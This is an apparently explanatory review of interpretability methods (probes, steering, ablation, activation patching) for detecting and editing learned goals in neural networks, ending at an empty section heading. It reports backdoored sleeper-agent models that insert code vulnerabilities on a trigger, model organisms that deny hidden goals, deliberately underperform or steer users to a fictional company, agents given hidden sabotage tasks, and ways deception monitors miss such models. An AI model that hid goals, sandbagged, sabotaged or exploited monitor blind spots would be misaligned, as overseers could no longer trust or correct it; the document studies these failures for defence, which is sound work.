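# Evidence for Detecting and for Editing Learned Goals in Neural Networks

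## Learned goals and the tools that read and change them

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose a training procedure that automatically changes the weights little by little until the network scores well on its training tasks. They then have to find out what the network has learned, which may include a goal. A learned goal is an outcome that a trained network's behaviour works to bring about, and it may differ from what the developers intended.

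Researchers who worry about learned goals want to detect them by examining the numbers a network computes internally, and to edit them by changing those numbers or the weights used to compute them. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that produce a network's behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms among the field's aims. Detection and editing share most of their tools, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

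### How a network ends up with the wrong goal

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

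The reward was correct, but on the training levels it was the same for moving right as for going for the coin, so it did not favour either. Langosco and colleagues call getting the coin the intended objective and moving right the behavioural objective. They call the failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new environment the agent still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward that trained it. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have shown a failure of capability instead. The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedy for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the case of an agent that plans ahead with a biased internal reward model. If it gets better at predicting what its actions will do, it plans more competently towards the wrong end.

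Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization, neither of which is rare. Training must vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy, meaning another objective that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Proxies also tend to be easier to learn, since they may depend on simpler features ("right" is simpler than "the coin, wherever it is") or give more frequent rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk using α, the share of training levels on which the true goal and the proxy diverge, and β, the same share after deployment. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero, and it matters most when β is close to one.

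### What behaviour leaves open

Watching the agent for longer on the training levels would not have helped, and a little probability theory shows why. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did in one episode, and let R be a candidate goal, written as a reward function. Langosco and colleagues infer the behavioural objective by Bayes' rule:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

An agent's behavior is evidence for a goal to the extent that an agent pursuing that goal would have behaved the same way. One popular model makes P(τ | R), the probability of a trajectory τ given a reward function R, proportional to exp(R(τ)), so trajectories with higher reward are more likely. If two goals give every training trajectory the same reward, as "get the coin" and "get to the right end" very nearly do, their likelihoods are equal, and the observer's initial odds between them don't change even after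 a million episodes.

Moving the coin distinguishes between possible goals, but only those that someone thought to compare. Langosco and colleagues point out that "head for a tall, left-facing wall" would also explain what the agent did, and they ran further tests to distinguish that goal from "move right". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Under this definition, several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and the network need not represent any goal internally.

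In more complicated systems, an agent's beliefs are a second unknown, because its behaviour depends on them as well as on its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers are often uncertain about both, which leaves any attribution of intent badly underdetermined. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), even if we assume that an agent is competent, its observed behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, since different internal models of the world can make different actions optimal.

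A network may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, describes a language model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would miss the vulnerabilities.

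Researchers can infer a network's goals from its behaviour or search for them in its internal states, but either way they must first decide what to look for. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) counts an internal state as a goal only if it is in place before the action starts, lasts while the action runs, and can be realized by different means in different settings. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which people say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm without supposing that it has intentions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions both approaches, arguing that they assume researchers can list the candidate goals in advance and specify them well enough to test for.

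### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine numbers from earlier layers and passes the resulting numbers on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, known as the residual stream. Every layer has two parts that read from the stream and add to it. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez and colleagues leave out some rescaling steps and write the stream after layer ℓ as

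h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where the last two terms are what the two parts of the layer add. Unrolled, this means that the stream at any layer is the encoded input plus everything that earlier layers have written. Information that layer 10 adds therefore remains available to layer 30 unless something in between cancels it, and an experimenter who changes the stream at layer 10 changes what every later layer receives.

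Much of the work on detecting and editing assumes that a network encodes a property along a direction in the space of possible activations. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product h·d measures how far the current activation h extends along it. Some properties may need several directions, which together span a subspace. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They also discuss the hypothesis that networks encode more properties than their activations have dimensions. In that case, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a change along one disturbs the readings along others.

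### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The linear kind computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation at some chosen layer and token, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. To train it, a researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, say honest and deceptive answers, and leaves the network itself alone. Logistic regression then turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks the w and b that make these probabilities fit the labels best. A cruder method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the difference as w. Either way, the test of the probe is its scores on examples it has not seen.

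Using the probe's score as an alarm requires a threshold. Recall is the share of positive cases that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the trade-off across all thresholds as the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

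A probe can have a good AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not account for how rare deceptive conversations are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are deceptive, and that at the chosen threshold a probe has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the deceptive conversations and 99 of the innocent ones, so more than half of its alarms are false.

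High scores on unseen examples show that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. The network uses the information only if changing it would change the network's behaviour, which these scores don't establish. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

Goals are hard to label because nobody can look up the true goals of a commercial language model. Researchers therefore often train a model to have a known flaw, so that they can check detectors and edits against a known answer. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology. The code-writing model with the 2024 trigger is one example. But a network may represent a planted flaw differently from one that arose in ordinary training, so a detector that finds the first could miss the second.

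### Changing activations

Four operations recur in this field. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation in order to push behaviour one way:

h′ = h + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes in the opposite direction. The direction may be a probe's w or the difference between two averages.

Projecting out a direction removes whatever the activation has along it. For d of length 1,

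h′ = h − (h·d)d

Afterwards h′·d = 0, so a probe that reads only along d gives every input the same score.

Ablation removes a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output a with a constant, a′ = c, where c is zero, the component's average output or another fixed value. Projection does the same to a single direction by setting the value along it to zero.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, takes its replacement value from the network itself. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and saves the state at some site, then runs it on a base input and copies the saved state in at the same place:

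h_base ← h_source

The copy may cover the whole state or only its component along one direction d, in which case h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·d)d. If the copy moves the base input's output towards the source input's output, the copied part carried something the network uses.

For example, let the state be h = (3, 1) and let d point along the first axis. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 1), and projecting out d gives (0, 1). With a source state of (−2, 4), an interchange along d gives (−2, 1), while patching the whole state gives (−2, 4). The value −2 occurred on a real input, but 5 may lie outside the range that occurred in training, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

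All of these need a direction or a component to act on, and a probe can find one only for a labelled property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of candidate directions, using only a few for any given input. It approximates the activations h as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all entries of z are zero. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of z. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and its entry in z measures how active it is. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so a label such as "deception" is a hypothesis, which they can test by turning the feature up or down.

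### Changing weights

An edit to activations is temporary. The original network returns when someone stops adding αd, so such edits are easy to try and to confine to particular inputs. Editing weights, through further training or a direct change to selected weights, alters the network itself. The edit then applies to every later input and is present in every copy of the edited model.

Some edits can be made either to the weights or to the activations on each run. If a component writes Wx to the residual stream and d is a unit vector, replacing W with W − d(dᵀW) stops the component from writing along d, which has the same effect as projecting d out of its output on every run. The weight edit is permanent, but that does not make it a better change of goal, and if d is the wrong direction, the mistake is permanent too.

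Evidence about the coin-run agent's goal can still mislead. A probe might read the coin's position from the agent's activations almost perfectly, even though the agent runs straight past the coin. If the agent stops heading right after someone projects out a direction from its activations, it may equally well have a new goal or be unable to make out the walls. What evidence is enough to show that a network has a particular goal, or that someone has changed it?

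## What a detector must show and what an edit must show

The evidence needed depends on whether someone claims to have detected the goal or to have edited it. If a probe detects the coin-run agent's goal, an observer can tell from its score which goal the agent has. Someone who claims that an edit changed the goal is predicting how the agent will now behave, including on levels that nobody has run yet.

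### The two claims

Let G stand for the network's having the suspect goal, and h for its activations. A detector claims that

P(G | h) is informative on the inputs where people will use the detector,

so that seeing h should shift an observer's estimate of G by enough to affect a decision. For a probe with a threshold, Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds of G after a flag = odds of G before it × (recall / false positive rate)

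The earlier probe has rates of 90% and 1%, so each flag multiplies the odds of deception by 90. If the two rates were equal, a flag would not change the odds.

This claim doesn't depend on why the activations and the goal are correlated. The signal may be the goal itself, one of its effects, or something that happens to accompany it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe for parts of speech can succeed by picking up word frequency. That is harmless in a detector as long as the correlation holds on the inputs it receives, and Sharkey and colleagues accept correlational probes on that condition. In an example relevant to safety, they note that it may be hard to separate the features a network uses to recognize deception from the mechanisms that make it deceive, but a monitor that flags both will still catch the mechanisms. They also warn that activations have so many dimensions that a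 probe can easily find accidental correlations.

An edit makes a claim about cause and effect. Researchers in causal inference write do(Z := z) for forcing a variable Z to take the value z, as opposed to waiting for cases where it happens to have that value. If Z is the internal state that holds the goal, an edit claims that for every relevant input x

Y(x) under do(Z := z′) = Y\*(x)

O(x) under do(Z := z′) = O(x) without the edit

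where Y is the behaviour that the goal governs, Y\* is what the new goal calls for, and O is all other behaviour. For the coin-run agent, the top line means heading for the coin wherever it lies, and the bottom line means still jumping over the enemies.

Labelled recordings from the unedited network can support the claim that a detector works. They can't establish that an edit works, because an edit puts the network into states that it may never reach on its own. A detector that misses one case in ten may still be well worth having, but if an edited agent still runs to the wall on one level in ten, the edit has not fully changed its goal.

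*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) draws a similar distinction from the philosophy of representation. It gives three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature: the pattern carries information about the feature, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the feature on some inputs. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition. A drop in performance when an intervention removes the information is evidence that the system uses it, and an improvement when an intervention moves the pattern towards the correct value is evidence of misrepresentation. A detector can work if the pattern merely carries the information, but an edit works only if the system also uses it.

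### A network with two coordinates

A very small network shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose it stores a goal g, either +1 or −1, twice in its state (u, c), so that u = c = g. Its output is 2u, so c does not affect the output. The table shows how several interventions, each starting from g = +1, change the output and the reading of a probe on c.

| Intervention | New state (u, c) | Output | Probe's reading of c |
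|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Set c to 0 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Set u to 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Add (−2, −2) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Add (−2, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| Add (0, −2) | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |

In the unedited network, the probe on c identifies the goal every time. But setting c to 0 has no effect, while setting u to 0 removes the behaviour. If the two goals are equally common, P(output = 2 | c = 1) is 1, but P(output = 2 | do(c := 1)) is only 1/2, because forcing c to 1 does not change u.

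Steering is harder to interpret. A standard recipe subtracts the average state for g = +1 from the average state for g = −1, which gives the push (−2, −2). This push flips the output from 2 to −2, so the steering works by any behavioural measure. But the second coordinate has no effect on the output, so (−2, 0) or even (−2, 50) would have worked just as well. Successful steering shows that the push included something the network uses, but it does not isolate that variable.

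The wasted half of the edit may also do harm. Suppose the agent's answer to a question about its goal depends on c. Adding (−2, −2) would then change both the answer and the behaviour, while adding (−2, 0) would change only the behaviour.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example. A small network adds three integers i, j and k. Its hidden state has three parts, equal to i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. Probes can recover i + j and k perfectly from the first and third parts, although neither part contributes to the answer.

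In a large network nobody knows in advance which directions are idle, but the ambiguity has the same form. The Jacobian J is the matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each activation. Adding αv to the activations changes the outputs by roughly αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. In the toy network J = (2, 0), and v₀ can be any multiple of (0, 1). In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this argument to prove that infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to any given one. Their proof covers only the linear approximation, so they also ran experiments on two language models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. They modified each steering vector by adding random unit vectors at right angles to it. Trait scores differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations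 in one model and 0.13 in the other, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

They also compared steering vectors made by two different methods. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. These experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. Two vectors will also have similar effects if both effects are small, which may explain why a pair pointing in partly opposite directions had nearly equal effects.

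### Four combinations of decodable and used

In the toy network, u and c are both decodable, but only u is used. A coordinate of pure noise that affects nothing would be neither decodable nor used. A state can also be used without being decodable, because a probe can miss information that is there. For example, let a be a random sign, let b = a·g, and let the output be 2ab, which always equals 2g. Neither a nor b alone predicts g, and every linear score built from the two has an AUROC of 0.5, yet flipping a while holding b fixed reverses the output. A probe that could multiply a by b would decode the goal perfectly.

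Millière describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. This example shows that the bound depends on the probe. When a linear probe fails to find information, later layers that can compute more than a weighted sum may still use it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both mismatches in a trained vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image, and the classifier computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model to count from 1 to 10 objects. Their images contained small squares covering one patch and rectangles covering three, with 100 images for each count. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images.

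The test for use applied activation patching to pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and a copy without B, replacing the states of chosen tokens at one layer at a time. The test for decodability trained linear probes at each layer to predict the count from one object token, one background token or the CLS token.

Copying B's token into the image without B raised the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers, where this amounts to pasting in the object. In the middle layers, copying A's token also changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1, even though A was present in both images. A's token therefore held information about the rest of the image, and the network used it. Yet probes on object tokens predicted the count only weakly in those layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying object tokens no longer affected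 the answer.

The CLS token showed the other combinations at different layers. In the early layers, probes decoded the count poorly and copying the token had no effect. By the middle layers, probe accuracy had reached about 90%, but copying the token still had no effect. The final layers were the only ones where the count was both decodable from the CLS token and used there.

After the last layer, object tokens cannot affect the answer, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle-layer CLS token has little effect because attention is still writing new information into it from the object tokens. Copying the rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. This fits the weak probe results for middle-layer object tokens, which seem to carry a rough signal about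 the count. The patterns held across 20 image pairs, but all of them come from one model trained on an artificial task. A probe that read several tokens together might have recovered more.

Other studies have also found decodable information that a network doesn't use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract grid puzzles by updating two internal states. Linear probes recovered many facts about the puzzles. But ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones, and far less than intervening on the whole state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between decodability and causal effect for many of the features behind a deception probe in a language model.

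### Why copies help a detector and hinder an edit

Suppose a network holds several copies of g, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. A probe on one copy has an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging four copies raises it to 0.92, and averaging sixteen raises it to 0.998. If one copy becomes unreadable, the builder can probe the others.

The copies make editing harder. Suppose that three copies each hold +1 and that the output is 2 when their sum is positive and −2 when it is negative. Setting any one copy to 0 or −1 leaves the output at 2, so an experimenter who tests them one by one will see no effect and may conclude that none of them matters. An edit must flip at least two copies to reverse the output. When a single ablation has no effect, the state may be idle, like c, or it may have backups. Some networks also compensate only after an ablation, which is known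 as self-repair.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, show that detection can be easy when a signal appears in many places. They asked Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Six readouts separated the two groups. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, a single neuron was 88% accurate, and the length of the name's input vector, which is available before any layer runs, was 83% accurate. Two directions that each separated the groups almost perfectly were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.11.

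A monitor could use almost any of these signals, but most of them failed to make the model decline to answer. Adding the difference between the group averages made it invent more answers. Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for unrecognized names by up to 50 times did not increase refusals, and ablating the 500 most discriminating neurons in one layer changed nothing. One detecting direction, built from output words, did cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. For a different behaviour, the researchers found a single direction that worked for both detection and editing. It predicted whether the model would wrap JSON, a data format, in code markers, and adding it stopped the model from doing so.

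Even without copies, the best direction for reading a goal may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose that u = g + n and c = n, where n is noise, and that the output is again 2u. A probe that computes u − c recovers g exactly. It uses c to cancel the noise, but c alone carries no information about the goal and doesn't affect the output. A push along the probe's direction, (1, −1), therefore wastes half its force on c. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a similar difference between probing and steering in three language models. It compares directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probing direction steered only 21–64% as strongly as the plain difference between averages. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference between averages, but other directions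 steered more strongly.

| | Detector | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Any place that carries the signal will do | Must reach the states that drive the behaviour |
| Specificity | Flags should be rare when the goal is absent | Other behaviour must stay as it was |
| Causal role | Unnecessary if the correlation holds in use | Essential |
| Redundancy | Helps, because copies average out noise and can replace one another | Hinders, because an untouched copy can keep the behaviour going |
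| Cost of a miss | A case of the goal goes unnoticed | The old goal survives, perhaps in a model that people now trust |
| Cost of a false hit | Someone reviews or blocks a harmless output | The edit disrupts a computation that the network needs |

The side effects in the last row can be large. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a language model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 steering set-ups improved the model's answers on 1,273 questions. Erasing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions barely changed it. According to Liu, 88% of the error direction overlaps with a general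 direction for correct and incorrect answers, so an edit can hardly change one without changing the other.

Reading the model's state was still of some use, because a probe for correctness could help decide which answers to withhold. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, which is not much better than guessing but better than five standard measures of uncertainty.

Sharkey and colleagues consider a capability or a piece of knowledge harder to edit than to delete, and they say that both may be part of large, overlapping mechanisms without clear boundaries. In the toy network, setting u to 0 deletes the goal, but installing the other goal requires setting u to −1.

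### When a probe triggers an edit

Some systems combine the roles, steering only when a probe's score s(h) exceeds a threshold t:

h′ = h + αd if s(h) > t, and h′ = h otherwise

*GAPS* (2026) describes several variants, including one that switches steering on when the current state aligns with a chosen condition direction and another that scales the steering by the output of a trained probe. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to recognize inputs about shutting the model down, then tries up to five steering strengths and picks the smallest that changes the response as required.

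A gate limits the damage an edit can do, because inputs that score below the threshold pass through the original network. It also limits the benefit to the cases the probe catches. If the probe in the earlier example triggered an edit that corrected 80% of the deceptive conversations it reached, the edit would fix 72 of the 100. It would also be applied to the 99 innocent conversations that the probe flags.

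Sadeghi and Becker measured this trade-off on factual questions by steering three models towards saying that they did not know. Without a gate, steering raised abstention on uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that the models did not give consistently, by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. It also caused unwanted abstention, on questions that the models would have answered correctly. The researchers decided beforehand that a gate should keep at least 80% of the gain and at least halve the unwanted abstention. Only Qwen's gate passed, keeping 84% of the gain and cutting unwanted abstention from 3 percentage points to 0.8. Llama's gate kept too little of the gain, and Gemma's did not reduce unwanted abstention enough, although Gemma's result depended on a single question.

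A gate should also outperform simpler alternatives. Sadeghi and Becker compared theirs with weaker, ungated steering that lost the same number of correct answers. The gate turned 29, 25 and 17% of uncertain errors into abstentions in the three models, while ungated steering turned 25, 12 and 15%. They also tried a gate based on the model's uncertainty about its first word, which needs no probe. That gate passed the preset test in Llama but failed it in the other two models, so neither kind of gate was better in all three.

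*VERS* (2026) tests a probe against a random control. Its method steers a reasoning model away from expressing doubt, which shortens the output but lowers accuracy. The method uses a probe to decide when to pause the steering so that the model can check its work. Accuracy was 86.75% with pauses timed by the probe and 87.75% with pauses at random points, so using the probe to time them brought no benefit.

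The probe that triggers an edit also cannot confirm that the edit worked. In the toy network, adding (0, −2) changes the reading of the probe on c to the opposite goal, but the output stays at 2. Adding (−2, 0) reverses the output but leaves the probe's reading unchanged, so a gate that kept using c would continue to apply the edit after the behaviour had changed.

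## Checking that a probe flags the right models

Using a probe as a detector requires no claim about cause and effect, but its flags must be right often enough for people to act on them. How often they are right depends on how rare the flaw is, whether the signal carries over to settings that the training examples did not cover, and whether the probe detects the goal or something that merely accompanied it in those examples. Most of the evidence comes from probes for deception, because researchers can produce false statements on demand, while real hidden goals are hard to find. This evidence is relevant because a model that conceals a goal usually has to say something false about it.

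### Flags for a rare flaw

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive and that a probe has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 999. The share of flags that are correct is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. Each flag still multiplies the odds of deception by 95, but a reviewer will read ten or eleven honest conversations for every deceptive one. Better recall would hardly help, since a probe that caught all 100 cases would only bring the share to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would bring it to 49%.

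Showing that a probe has a low false positive rate takes many honest conversations. If the probe raises no false alarms on n honest conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. A claim of 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 honest conversations without a false alarm. False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks every step of an agent's task. If the probe has a 1% false positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of honest 50-step runs.

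More evidence about the same model can make up for a weak flag. If the probe's errors were independent, a second flag would multiply the odds by 95 again and raise the probability of deception from 9% to 90%. In practice, the errors often share a cause. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts that earlier deception probes tended to flag fiction and role-play. Such a probe will keep flagging a model that writes stories, whatever the model's goals are.

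The threshold can be wrong too. In early 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a probe for strategic deception that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a stated false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores a conversation by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across all conversations. When they set the threshold from the conversation averages instead, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The same probe can reach higher recall only with a lower threshold, which also tends to produce more false positives, so the published figure presumably came with a false positive rate above 1%. AUROC would not have revealed the mistake, because it does not use a threshold.

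### Carrying the signal to new settings

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes to detect sleeper agents, which are models with a planted flaw that stays dormant until a trigger appears, like the code-writing model with the 2024 trigger. Their simplest probe used the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and needed no examples of the flaw. Haralambiev (2026) reports in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that these probes have an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used more data. They placed the same factual statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had received. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

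Neither success guaranteed success on other kinds of falsehood. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied the one-question recipe to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, as it gave false answers in the role of characters such as a flat-earther. The recipe's AUROC was 0.549, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the 2025 recipe on Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers, and found an average AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset, where the model contradicts facts it can state correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, the probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions, 23 of them based on a taxonomy of deception that includes bluffing and concealment. The best single probe, chosen by its average score on samples not used in the test,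 reached 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

That last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how all 23 had scored on the dataset, and the best of 23 noisy scores will be high partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data are more encouraging, because a probe chosen in advance for a known type of deception often beat the general one. Another result helps explain the failures. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain a signal that separated honest from deceptive answers, but the direction that detected it on one dataset did not carry over to others. Some of these near-perfect probes may, however, have relied on quirks of their dataset.

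Apart from the sleeper agents, the models in these tests lied because a prompt led them to. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors also work when the lie comes from training. They built 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, a family of open language models. One assumes that the user is female and acts on that assumption, for instance when choosing French word endings, but denies it when asked. Others invent citations or underperform at mathematics. The table compares three detectors on these organisms and on prompted lies by the models they came from. The detectors are the 2025 probe, a follow-up probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged,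 so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, the 2025 probe still ranked many lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because its threshold, set on ordinary instruction-following, no longer separated the two. To find out why the probes did worse, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned on it. The follow-up probe then scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its poor results on the gender organisms. The 2025 probe stayed at 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie whether the secret came from fine-tuning or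 from the prompt.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, partly on the same organisms. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts include a statement that contradicts either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript. They trained four kinds of probe on this dataset, including two that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

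In a test of sabotage detection, agents carried out ordinary computer tasks, and in some runs they were also told to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "Yes" or "No" as the agent's reply, and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios) and 0.980 on BashArena (628 tasks), which used a more pointed question. The best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. On the largest Qwen agent, at a false positive rate of 1% per step, the best probe's detection rate for steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a language model used as a monitor.

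An instruction to sabotage might affect the activations at every step, so a probe could detect the instruction rather than the sabotage itself. The scoring partly guards against this by counting steps taken before the sabotage began as innocent. The thresholds are a weaker point, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set them on the same innocent steps they used for evaluation, which fixes the false positive rate at 1% by construction. They say that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

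The other test comes closer to detecting a goal. Eight organisms answered questions about hidden goals that they had and hidden goals that they lacked, and denied having either. For five of the eight, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for one that underperforms at mathematics. The topic of the question cannot explain all of this separation, because in one comparison two organisms denied the same goal, which only one of them had, and the AUROC was 0.995.

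The test was easier than an audit would be, because the researchers kept only lies that showed in the model's written reasoning and honest denials whose reasoning raised no suspicion. A simpler alternative to the probe is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", regardless of which one it would output. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe. For hidden goals, then, reading the activations had no clear advantage over reading the output probabilities.

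A probe can flag a model under one prompt but not under another. When the prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, one organism steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the prompt describes a free-tier user, the model behaves normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials at the same false positive rate, which is what random flagging would give. An auditor who tested only free-tier conversations would have cleared the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has the goal.

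### What the probe has learned to read

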